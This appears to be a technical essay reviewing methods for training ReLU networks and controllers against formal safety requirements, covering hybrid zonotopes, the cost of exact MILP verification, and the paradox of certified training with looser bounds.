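Chung and Kousik's method represents sets as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Intervals, parallelograms and some hexagons are zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope also allows binary coefficients, which must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. The binary coefficients let one formula describe several separate pieces. For example, 1.5·zb + 0.5·zc, with zb equal to −1 or 1 and zc anywhere from −1 to 1, describes both the interval from −2 to −1 and the interval from 1 to 2. Hybrid zonotopes can therefore represent non-convex input sets and unsafe regions.

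The graph of a ReLU between −a and a consists of two line segments that meet at the origin, and one binary coefficient selects the segment. To describe everything a network can output, Chung and Kousik combine the input set with one such graph per unit, then add equations that tie each unit's input to the previous layer's outputs. Each unit adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the size of the network, whereas in a method they published in 2021 it grew exponentially. The description is exact as long as every unit's input stays between −a and a.

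The collision set is the intersection of the set of outputs with the unsafe region. The network is safe if this set is empty, meaning that no coefficients satisfy all the equations and limits in a feasibility MILP. (One aside in the paper mistakenly equates infeasibility with a collision.) A second MILP minimises the scale r of the input set. Its optimum, r\*, is the smallest unsafe scale, and the exact loss would be 1 − r\*.

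Since they regard the gradient of this MILP as uninformative, they train on a surrogate loss computed from a smoothed version of the program. In this version, each binary coefficient can take any value between −1 and 1, and a logarithmic barrier with weight μ keeps every variable strictly inside its limits. The surrogate loss is 1 − r̃, where r̃ is the scale that the smoothed program returns. One round of training goes as follows.

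1. Build the program's matrices from the current weights.
2. Solve the smoothed program with Mandi and Guns's solver, stopping at μ = 0.1.
3. Differentiate the KKT conditions with Hu and colleagues' formulas to find how r̃ depends on each matrix entry.
4. Backpropagate from the matrix entries to the weights and update them with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

Every fifth iteration, the training procedure also solves the exact feasibility MILP and stops if this proves the network safe. Any other complete verifier could replace the MILP.

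### What a negative surrogate loss proves

Relaxing the binary coefficients can only add points to the collision set. If μ is close to 0, the smallest scale at which the relaxed set contains a point, r̃, is therefore no larger than r\*, the smallest scale for the true set. When the surrogate loss 1 − r̃ is negative, r̃ is above 1, so r\* is above 1 too and the network is safe. A positive surrogate loss does not prove that the network is unsafe, because it may come from points that only the relaxation allows.

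At μ = 0.1, a negative surrogate loss no longer proves that the network is safe, because the barrier pushes r̃ upwards. For example, minimising r with a single barrier that keeps it above 0.95 gives 0.95 + μ = 1.05. The surrogate loss would then be −0.05, although an unsafe input exists at scale 0.95. The exact check guards against this error. It also saves time because, as Chung and Kousik note, a network can become safe long before the surrogate loss turns negative.

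The surrogate is very loose for the tent network. When a relaxed ReLU with range −a to a receives z, it can output as much as (z + a)/2. Chung and Kousik used a = 50 in their main experiment, which lets the first unit of the tent network output up to 25 even at x = 0. The relaxed program can therefore find an "unsafe" output at the centre of the input set, so without the barrier, r̃ is 0 for every w above 0.016, although the network itself is safe for any w below 0.8. Even with the smallest valid range, a = 1.5, r̃ is 0 for every w above 0.53.

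In this example, the relaxation removes the gradient it was meant to supply. The exact r\* equals 0.4/w and has derivative −0.4 at w = 1, while the relaxed value has derivative 0. With μ = 0.1, the barrier keeps r̃ above 0 and makes it depend slightly on the weights, so the gradient comes entirely from the barrier. The relaxed worst-case violation, with the tighter bounds from interval arithmetic, is w·(1 + t)/2 − 0.4. At w = 1 and t = 0.5, its derivatives with respect to w and t are 0.75 and 0.5. The exact derivatives are 0.5 and 1, so both signs are correct without a barrier.

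Chung and Kousik's own networks were probably similar. Their inputs ranged only from −1 to 1, and with a = 50 each relaxed unit could output about 25 whatever the input was. If so, the barrier supplied most of the gradient there too. Adam would have helped, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so even a tiny gradient produces a step of roughly the full learning rate.

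### Eight networks driven to safety

In the main experiment, Chung and Kousik first trained networks with two inputs and two outputs to approximate the function

f(x) = (x1² + sin x2, x2² + sin x1).

The input set was the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the unsafe region was the square of outputs from 1 to 2. The function enters that region (at x = (1, 1), both outputs are about 1.84), so the networks started out unsafe. Training on the surrogate loss then made all eight safe:

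| Hidden units | Iterations | Seconds per training step | Seconds per exact check | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.140 | 0.026 | 2.8 |
| 120 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 240 | 5 | 11.9 | 0.32 | 47.9 |
| 120 + 120 | 5 | 11.8 | 0.42 | 47.4 |
| 80 + 80 + 80 | 5 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 48.7 |

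The 2021 method took 3.7 seconds for 10 units and 1,598 seconds for 20, and timed out at 30. The new method is a large improvement for computing with exact output sets.

The experiment is a rather easy test of the gradient. Four of the eight networks were safe at the first check, after only four weight updates. Chung and Kousik ran each configuration once, because the old method was so slow, and left the original prediction loss out of this comparison. They report running times but not how well the networks still approximated f afterwards.

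Although solving a MILP can take exponentially long in the worst case, the exact check took 0.32 seconds at 240 units, while one training step on the surrogate took 11.9 seconds, about 37 times as long. Computing the gradient took 97.9% of that step. Differentiating the KKT conditions requires inverting matrices with a row for every variable, and the time this takes grows with the cube of their size. Chung and Kousik suggest checking more often for larger networks, since a check takes so little time by comparison.

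Much of this computation may be avoidable. The matrix inversions give the derivative of the whole solution, but computing the loss gradient requires only the derivative of one number. When that number is the optimal value of a linear program, the shadow prices supply its derivative with respect to every matrix entry, and an interior-point solver computes those prices along with the solution. With a barrier, the prices give the derivative of the objective including its logarithmic terms, so the result would differ slightly from the derivative of r̃. Chung and Kousik propose another speed-up, Mandi and Guns's self-dual form, which also had the lowest regret of the variants on the scheduling task.

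### A controller and a parked car

Two demonstrations applied the method to problems with non-convex unsafe regions. In one, a network with three hidden units controlled a point mass by setting its acceleration. The goal was forward invariance, which means that every state in the safe set leads to another state in the set, so a system that starts there never leaves. The safe set was a non-convex union of two shapes, and the unsafe region was everything else inside a much larger box. The box had to be large because gradient descent could otherwise have met the requirement by moving the next states outside it.

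Training started from a deliberately bad controller and took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. The exact check then proved the trained controller forward-invariant. Chung and Kousik describe this result as highly sensitive to the settings. Training failed to reach a safe controller when the learning rate was too high or when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. Small or badly scaled gradients from the surrogate would explain the failure without Adam, though other explanations are possible. The result also depended on which coefficients they scaled.

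The other demonstration was a car that parks by drifting sideways into a gap. The equations of motion were unknown, so one network learned from recorded trajectories to predict where the car goes. A second network chose the manoeuvre for each starting position. After 80 iterations and 13.7 seconds, the exact check confirmed that every predicted path from a small starting area reached the goal and missed the obstacles, with a margin for prediction error. That margin is the largest error found by sampling, so the guarantee could fail if the sample missed a larger one. NeuralPARC, an earlier method from the same group, needed 9.5 seconds to compute its safe sets and then 0.6 seconds for each of the 75 cases it distinguishes. Chung and Kousik consider both methods effective but difficult to compare directly, because the two have slightly different goals.

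The method also cannot determine whether a safe network exists for a given problem. If training fails, the cause may be a poor gradient, poor settings or an impossible requirement.

Chung and Kousik compare their method with their own earlier ones but not with the gradient of the exact program, which they had ruled out, so the case for the surrogate remains untested. They cite the 2021 work on Lyapunov-stable controllers, which had trained on such a gradient, but set it aside because it handles only "simple constraints". Their own timings suggest that minimising r exactly and differentiating the result, as the 2021 team did, would be practical at this scale. Minimising r might take longer than the 0.32 seconds the yes/no check took, and the gap could widen quickly in bigger networks. But at 240 units the exact program could take more than 30 times as long as that check and still take less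 time per step than the surrogate.

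## Why is an exact verifier seldom the training loss even where its gradient exists?

Chung and Kousik's exact check took a third of a second on a network with 240 hidden units, so solver time is no reason to avoid exact verification for networks of that size. Image classifiers can have tens of thousands of ReLUs, and training one with an exact verifier would require solving a verification program for every image in every epoch.

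### What a solve costs

Deciding whether a ReLU network is unsafe on an input set is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one, or proves that none exists, in time polynomial in the network's size. Finding the size of the worst violation is at least as hard. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call formal verification "NP-complete and slow", although they help develop the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN.

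Exact verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output if their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true part beyond the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and nothing otherwise. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the true/false choice obtained by rounding them. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if the puzzle has a solution, so an exact verifier would solve the puzzle.

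Such networks are contrived, but Soltanalian shows that adding a little randomness to their weights need not make them easy to verify exactly. The result covers networks of this kind whose weights lie between −1 and 1, with random noise of standard deviation about 0.0005 added to every weight. If an exact verifier had a polynomial expected running time on all the noisy networks, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

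The proof relies on the stronger fact that, in these puzzles, it is hard even to tell a list whose clauses can all be true from one in which every choice violates at least a tenth of them. The network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3·m in the second. The noise moves the output by at most about 0.009·m on average, too little to cross a threshold halfway between the two. The chance that noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8).

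The theorem concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. For those the evidence is measured solve times. Tjeng and colleagues gave theirs for handwritten-digit classifiers and perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel, on eight processors and with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image:

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, on average | Mean time per image |
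|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, upper bound on the loss | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Same architecture, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |
| Larger convolutional, upper bound on the loss | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, another upper bound | 500 | 298 | 312.43 s |

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so 50 passes through it would need three million solves. These would take 122 days at 3.52 seconds each, or almost 13 years at 135.74 seconds each.

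The solves for different images are independent, so running them on more computers shortens training. But the weights change after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest solve in its batch. With batches of 100 images, 50 passes over the training set take 30,000 steps. If every solve took 3.52 seconds and ran on its own machine, training would last 29 hours. But on the adversarially trained convolutional network, the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on 3% of the test images. A typical batch would contain about three such images and take the full 1,200 seconds, so training would last 417 days.

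Even these figures underestimate the time needed to train on the worst-case violation, because Tjeng and colleagues timed the yes/no question of whether a violation exists, which a solver can often answer without finding the largest one.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Organisers of a yearly competition run research groups' tools on shared problems with fixed time limits, including ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The 186 ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered each one within 116 seconds.

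Larger image classifiers are still difficult to verify. With 100 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN answered 64.5% of the questions about CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 87.5% of those about TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both benchmarks exclude images that a quick bound could prove safe, so the percentages would be higher on ordinary test images. They also measure how often the verifier reached a verdict, not how often it found the worst case.

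α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,373 questions in the main track, with a combined time limit of 132.2 hours, or about 141 seconds per question. The winning team uses a mixed-integer program only for smaller networks. A couple of minutes per image is reasonable for checking a finished classifier. For training it is hopeless, since three million solves would take 35 days even at one second each.

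### When the solver runs out of time

One way to save time is to stop every solve after, say, a second and train on whatever the solver has by then. A solver maximising the violation will have a lower and an upper bound on the true maximum. The lower bound is the violation at the best input it has found, and the upper bound is the largest relaxed maximum among the branches it has not yet discarded.

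Both have gradients. Suppose the solver has only relaxed the tent network's program once and has come across the input x = 0.42. At w = 1 and t = 0.5 this gives:

| Quantity | Value | Derivative in w | Derivative in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation at the best input found, x = 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Worst-case violation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Upper bound from the relaxation | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

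The gradient at x = 0.42 is correct for that input, but its t component is zero, even though lowering t to 0.4 would make the network safe. Lowering w to 0.95 fixes the output at x = 0.42 but leaves a peak of 0.475 at x = 0.5. The gradient of the upper bound has the right signs here but the wrong proportions, because some of the decrease in the bound comes from tightening the relaxation.

The upper bound is also flawed as a loss because it depends on how far the solver got. In this example, one more split lowers the bound from 0.35 to 0.1 with no change in the weights. A small change in the weights can also alter the order in which the solver explores its branches, so the bound it reaches when time runs out can jump even though the worst-case violation is continuous in the weights.

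Stopping the solver early does not change the gradient if the best input found so far is already the true worst input, though nobody can know that it is without a proof. The solver would spend the remaining time only on proving that no other input is worse. Training does not need this proof, so the extra time does not improve the gradient.

Faster methods already supply both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Tjeng and colleagues divide robust training into adversarial training, which minimises a lower bound, and certified training, which minimises an upper bound. A local search finds bad inputs in a few gradient steps, which gives a lower bound, and bound propagation computes an upper bound with computation comparable to running the network. The bounds from an interrupted MILP solver would have to be tighter by enough to justify its running time.

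### One worst input at a time

A completed solve still describes the network at only one input, and after a training step a different input may be the worst. Suppose a controller has to keep a car in its lane. From one starting position the car crosses the right edge by 0.50 metres, and from another it crosses the left edge by 0.49. Raising the weight p shifts every path to the right, and lowering the weight q narrows the swings on both sides. Near the current weights, p = 0 and q = 0, the overshoots are

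right: 0.50 + p + 0.2·q, left: 0.49 − p + 0.2·q.

The verifier reports only the larger one, and training takes steps of size 0.1 against its gradient:

| Step | p | q | Right overshoot | Left overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.396 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.492 | 0.482 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.06 | 0.388 | 0.578 |

Each gradient is exact, yet the first step raises the worst overshoot from 0.500 to 0.586. The next step undoes the change in p and lowers the worst overshoot to 0.492. After two solves and two steps, the worst overshoot has fallen by 0.008, entirely because of the change in q.

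If training used both inputs at every step, it could average their gradients to (0, 0.2), leave p unchanged, and lower both overshoots by 0.004 per step. Its long-run progress would be the same, so switching between the inputs does not slow training much in this example. But switching makes the violation rise and fall by nearly 0.1 while the underlying improvement is 0.004 per step, and the final network depends on which step is last. Shorter steps make the swings smaller, but once the two overshoots are level, the worst case still alternates between the two edges.

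How much this matters depends on the task. In a batch of 100 images, each image has its own worst perturbation, so a step averages 100 gradients. A controller, however, may have only one or two verification programs for its whole state space. Counterexample-guided training is less affected because it keeps old counterexamples.

### Adversarial training with a perfect attack

Where the envelope theorem applies, the gradient of the worst-case violation is the one that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues would compute if its local search always found the worst input. So even if the solves took no time, an exact verifier could change only the input at which the gradient is computed, apart from the correction needed when that input lies on a ReLU boundary.

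Tjeng and colleagues measured how often the local search fails. For perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel, it found an adversarial image for 4.11% of the test images on one network, while the exact verifier found one for 4.38%. On a network of the same architecture trained for perturbations of 0.4, the search found 39.22% and the exact verifier 48.98%. The search missed about one vulnerable image in sixteen in the first case and one in five in the second. It was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial image was close to the perturbation limit. For small perturbations, a perfect attack would therefore mostly add gradients from images on which the network is only just unsafe. It could make a real difference for large perturbations if it were fast enough to use in training.

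Adversarial training also tends to leave networks hard to verify, and training with a perfect attack might not change that. In the solve times above, the adversarially trained convolutional network took almost 40 times as long per image as the bound-trained one of the same architecture. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial images for 4.21% of the adversarially trained network's test images and could not settle another 3.00%, so its true error lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. The bound-trained network's true error is 4.38%, so either network could be the more robust one.

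### Training for easy verification

The worst-case violation depends on what a network outputs and not on how it computes it. On the inputs from 0.6 to 1, both units of the tent network are always on, and the verification program needs no binary variables. The first unit's output there is simply x, which one could also compute as

0.8 + ReLU(x − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − x).

The rewritten network has the same outputs and the same worst-case violation, but both new units switch between active and inactive within the input set, so they are unstable and each needs a binary variable. A loss consisting only of the violation is equal for the two networks, so training on it does not favor the one that is easier to verify.

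Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a competition benchmark on this principle. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units, according to Kaulen and colleagues. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the verification problems.

The number of unstable units predicts solve times better than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured a network with 48,064 ReLUs that took about a third as long per image as an adversarially trained one with a tenth as many, because the larger network had fewer unstable units. The number of labels that a quick bound could rule out also mattered. The tightness of the bounds L and U has a large effect too. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate bounds of each unit with a single symmetric range, the mean time for the main MILP on one network rose from 0.08 to 133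 seconds, and computing the bounds took more than an hour per image. Chung and Kousik's hybrid zonotopes use such a symmetric range, so a tighter encoding might make their exact check faster still.

Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a penalty to the training loss to favour stable units. Tsay notes that such penalties have since sped up classifier verification, and that networks trained for certified robustness tend to have fewer unstable units anyway. His own work applies the idea to networks that replace a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. The MILP encodes these networks with the same big-M formulation as in verification, and the solver slows down for the same reasons.

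Ordinary gradient descent can minimize Tsay's penalties because interval arithmetic consists of sums, products with weights, and max(0, ·), all of which backpropagation can differentiate. One term penalizes the distance between L and U, summed over all hidden units. Another penalizes unstable units, and a third penalizes the gap between the LP relaxation and the network's output at each training input. In the tent network, that gap is 0.25 at x = 0.5.

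The gradient of that gap comes from the shadow prices of a linear program, so training never has to solve a MILP. The shadow prices show how the gap responds to a change in a weight when L and U stay fixed. Changing a weight also changes L and U, and adding the penalty on the distance between them approximately accounts for this.

Training with Tsay's penalties reduced MILP solve times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with training without them, while keeping accuracy competitive. A reduction that large would shorten a three-hour solve to about a second. This is the best case, and the tests used benchmark functions and a stochastic planning problem rather than safety requirements.

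A penalty for easy verification can conflict with reducing the violation, so it can't replace the violation as a training loss. In the tent network on the full interval from −1 to 1, the second unit receives x − t and is unstable at t = 0.5. The smallest change to t that stabilises it is raising t to 1, which keeps the unit off for every input. The program then needs one binary variable instead of two, but the output rises to 1 and the violation grows from 0.1 to 0.6. Gradient descent on the violation would instead reduce t.

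### Small controllers

Much of the case against exact solves rests on image classifiers and may not apply to controllers. A controller may have a few hundred ReLUs or fewer, and a training step may need only two solves instead of one per example. At one second per solve, 10,000 steps would take under six hours. The 2021 team's exact-gradient method needed less than four minutes for its pendulum. When every solve finishes, training also avoids the problems of early stopping.

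Results from the 2025 competition give this reply some support. One benchmark tests whether a controller for a simulated 2D quadrotor is stable, using a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, as well as all 12 in a set of safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its developers say that the clipping method of Zhou and colleagues can more than halve the running time on networks used to prove stability.

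This support is limited, though. The quadrotor network was trained on a verifier's bounds, which tends to make networks easy to verify, and each question covered only a ring-shaped slice of the state space. The 12 certificate questions were harder for some tools, with the runner-up answering 10 and the third-placed tool 8. Those questions cover the whole state space, and fewer units are likely to be stable over such a large set than around a single image.

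Using small networks also doesn't give the gradient more information about the state space, and it has the least when it comes from only one or two worst states. Solve time still grows with the size of the system, and training the 3D quadrotor with exact gradients took 65.7 hours.

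## Does a tighter bound make a better training loss?

Certified training replaces the exact worst-case loss with an upper bound that is quick to compute. For a classifier, the bound limits how far each wrong class's score can rise above the right one's over all allowed perturbations. Training then minimises the usual classification loss on those worst-case scores. A low enough bound proves the network safe, but some bounds are much closer to the exact value than others. The closest bound does not necessarily make the best training loss, because closeness is not all that matters.

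### Three bounds on the tent network

With a threshold of 0.6, the tent network is safe at w = 1 and t = 0.5, but the LP relaxation is too loose to prove it.

Interval arithmetic gives an even looser bound because it keeps only a range for each unit, here 0 to 1 for the first and 0 to 0.5 for the second. Its upper bound on the output combines the first unit's largest value with the second's smallest, which gives 1·1 − 2·0 = 1. No input produces this combination, because the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.

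| Method | Formula for the largest output | Value | Derivative in w | Derivative in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | w·t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LP relaxation | w·(1 + t)/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic | w | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interval bound does not depend on t, because for any t between 0 and 1 the second unit is off for some inputs, so its smallest output is 0. Lowering t would reduce the true maximum faster than lowering w would, but the gradient of the interval bound with respect to t is zero.

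Loose bounds also change networks that already meet the requirement. Suppose training takes steps of size 0.1 and stops when the bound drops below 0.6. The exact value is below 0.6 from the start, so training on it changes nothing. Training on the relaxed bound takes two steps, which bring w to 0.85 and t to 0.40 and lower the peak of the tent from 0.5 to 0.34. Training on the interval bound takes five steps, which halve w and lower the peak to 0.25. A prediction loss would counteract these changes, and the final network would be a compromise. Researchers call this effect over-regularisation, and it is the main reason to expect tighter bounds to train better.

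Linear bound propagation usually gives a bound between the interval bound and the exact value. The best-known version, published as both CROWN and DeepPoly, encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L), and the lower line is h ≥ z if U > −L and h ≥ 0 otherwise. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives a linear function of the input, whose maximum is easy to compute. For the tent network, the lines are h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≥ 0, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1.

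CROWN therefore does no better than interval arithmetic here, but a variant called α-CROWN tunes the slope of the lower line. With h2 ≥ 0.25·(x − 0.5), the output is at most 0.75 at every x, which is the same bound the LP relaxation gives.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound. They first measured each bound's tightness on a network trained in the ordinary way, by plotting the share of images the bound could certify against the size of the perturbation and taking the area under the curve. After training with each bound, they counted the test images that the same bound could certify.

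The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). These are the results for convolutional networks, with certified images in per cent:

| Bound | Tightness | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
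| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ propagates zonotopes, and CROWN-IBP computes the hidden units' ranges with interval arithmetic and only the final bound with CROWN. The loosest bound won on all four data sets. In two further tests with fully connected networks it won on MNIST and lost narrowly to CROWN-IBP on Fashion-MNIST, 40.4% to 41.1%.

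If one bound certifies everything that another does, the best weights for the looser bound score at least as well under the tighter one. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, tightness alone would determine which of two such bounds gives better results. hBox is provably tighter than interval arithmetic in this sense, yet training with it gave worse results. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find the best weights for hBox.

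### Jumps and sensitivity

They blame two properties of the losses, one of which is discontinuity. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line can make the bound jump, as it does in the tent network at t = 0. For t just above 0, the second unit's range extends further below zero than above it, so CROWN uses h2 ≥ 0 and the bound on the output is 1. For t just below 0, CROWN uses h2 ≥ x − t, and the bound is 2·(1 + t), or almost 2. The true maximum is 0 at t = 0 and doesn't jump there.

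At t = −0.01, the bound is 1.98 and its derivative in t is 2, so gradient descent lowers t. This moves t away from the jump, even though the bound is only 1 on the other side, because the gradient contains no information about the far side of a jump.

hBox jumps for a different reason. In an example from the paper, two identical units both compute ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox ignores that they are identical and gives a lower bound of −1 − w. As w approaches 1 this bound approaches −2, and at w = 1, where both units become stable, it jumps to 0.

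The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound can become as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. The interval bound is piecewise linear along that line, but CROWN and DeepZ multiply by ratios such as U/(U − L), and these ratios compound from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows the bound to be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

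By this account, interval arithmetic trains best because it is the only one of the five bounds with neither fault. hBox has jumps, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both faults. The rest of the ranking fits this account less well, because CROWN-IBP beat both hBox and DeepZ on SVHN and CIFAR-10 despite having one more fault than either.

A more controlled experiment supports the part about jumps. The researchers widened the interval bounds before every ReLU by a fixed amount, and compared this smooth version with others that widened them by smaller amounts, which jumped as the bounds changed. All the versions with jumps are therefore tighter than the smooth one. With a maximum widening of 2, the smooth version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. A version with one jump per unit of L or U certified 78.3%, so its tighter bounds helped more than the jumps hurt. But 100 jumps per unit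 reduced the figure to 68.0%, and 300 reduced it to 24.9%.

The researchers also tried to repair the tighter bounds. Always using h ≥ z as CROWN's lower line removes the jumps that come from switching between lines, but it creates new ones where a unit becomes permanently off. Training with the repaired bounds never gave better results than training with interval arithmetic.

### Smoothing the loss

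If jumps and local optima cause the paradox, smoothing the loss should weaken it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding small random changes to all the network's weights and minimising the average loss, in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They prove that this average has derivatives of every order even if the original loss jumps, provided the original loss does not grow too fast.

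They estimated the gradient of the average in two ways. The first, PGPE, uses only values of the loss. It draws a random change ε, computes the loss with ε added to the weights and with ε subtracted, and multiplies the difference by ε. Averaging over many draws gives the step direction. The second, RGS, needs less computation and averages ordinary gradients at the shifted weights.

Near the jump in the tent network, the two methods give slopes of opposite sign. At t = −0.01 with a change of 0.05, PGPE compares the bound at t = 0.04 (1) with the bound at t = −0.06 (1.88). The slope between them is −8.8, so descent raises t across the jump. RGS averages the derivatives at the same two points, 0 and 2, and gets 1, so descent still lowers t. RGS misses the jump for the same reason as the formula that Sornwanee criticised, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that it generally cannot find the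 minimum of a step function.

With PGPE, the ranking changed. These are the percentages of test images that a complete verifier certified on small convolutional networks with 5,000 to 7,000 weights:

| Data set and perturbation | Interval, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | Interval, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
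| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

The interval bound performed best in every comparison with ordinary gradients, while the tighter DeepPoly bound performed best in every comparison with PGPE. DeepPoly with PGPE was the best combination overall at smaller perturbations, but interval training with ordinary gradients was still better at larger ones.

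The reversal overstates the benefit of smoothing, because PGPE made interval training worse in every row. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it also made DeepPoly training worse, and DeepPoly ranked higher only because interval training worsened more. With 256 evaluations per step, PGPE explores at most 128 directions in a space of thousands of weights, which slows learning. Even so, some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs.

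RGS needs only two gradients per step, so Balauca and colleagues could use it on larger networks. They trained networks with 281,000 weights on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255. With DeepPoly and RGS, 54.9% of images were certified, compared with 45.4% for interval training. DeepPoly without any smoothing reached 53.2%, so most of the advantage came from the tighter bound. The paradox therefore does not always hold. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large perturbations and certified each network with the same bound they trained it on, whereas Balauca and colleagues used a complete verifier for every network.

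At 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified only 25.3%, against 29.1% for interval training. Starting from the interval-trained weights raised its result to 29.3%, just 0.2 percentage points above interval training. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make many more units unstable, so a network needs the strong regularisation of interval bounds to remain verifiable.

PGPE can also train on quantities that have no useful gradient. The researchers used it with α-CROWN, which they treat as non-differentiable because of its internal tuning. They suggest that PGPE would also work with branch-and-bound verifiers on very small networks, such as those used in aircraft control or medical devices.

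In principle, this extends even to the yes/no verdict. With the original threshold of 0.4 and t = 0.5, the tent network is unsafe when w is at least 0.8. If w is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the network is unsafe in 97.7% of draws, and the derivative of this share with respect to the mean is 0.54. Estimating this derivative would take many exact solves per training step, and with a standard deviation of 0.01, practically every draw would return "unsafe".

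### Where the exact value would stand

Neither group trained on exact values, so their rankings do not show where an exact loss would rank. An exact loss would not have the jumps, because a small change in the weights can change the worst-case violation only slightly. It would also not over-regularise, because it would not change the weights of a safe network.

An exact value can still be sensitive to the weights. Suppose the tent network's second unit computed ReLU(v·x − 0.5), with v close to 1. The peak would be at x = 0.5/v with height 0.5·w/v, a ratio of weights, while the interval bound would still be w. Larger networks can produce more complicated ratios because the worst input solves a system of equations whose coefficients depend on the weights. The exact value also has kinks where two inputs tie for worst, and it can have local minima.

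Training on the exact violation would have another drawback at large perturbations if Balauca and colleagues are right about regularisation. Interval bounds indirectly penalise unstable units, because those units' ranges inflate the bound. Without this penalty, exact training could produce a network that is safer than an interval-trained one but too hard for any verifier to certify in a reasonable time.

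### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods use a loss between the two extremes. MTL-IBP minimises α times the loss from interval bounds plus 1 − α times the loss at an adversarial example found by local search. SABR applies interval arithmetic only to a small box around such an example.

With the tent network's output in place of the loss and α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP mixture is 0.1·1 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.55. A SABR box from x = 0.45 to x = 0.55 also gives 0.55. Both values are below the threshold of 0.6, so neither method would change the safe network. But neither value proves the network safe, because the mixture can be lower than the true worst case and the small box leaves out most inputs, so a complete verifier has to check the network after training.

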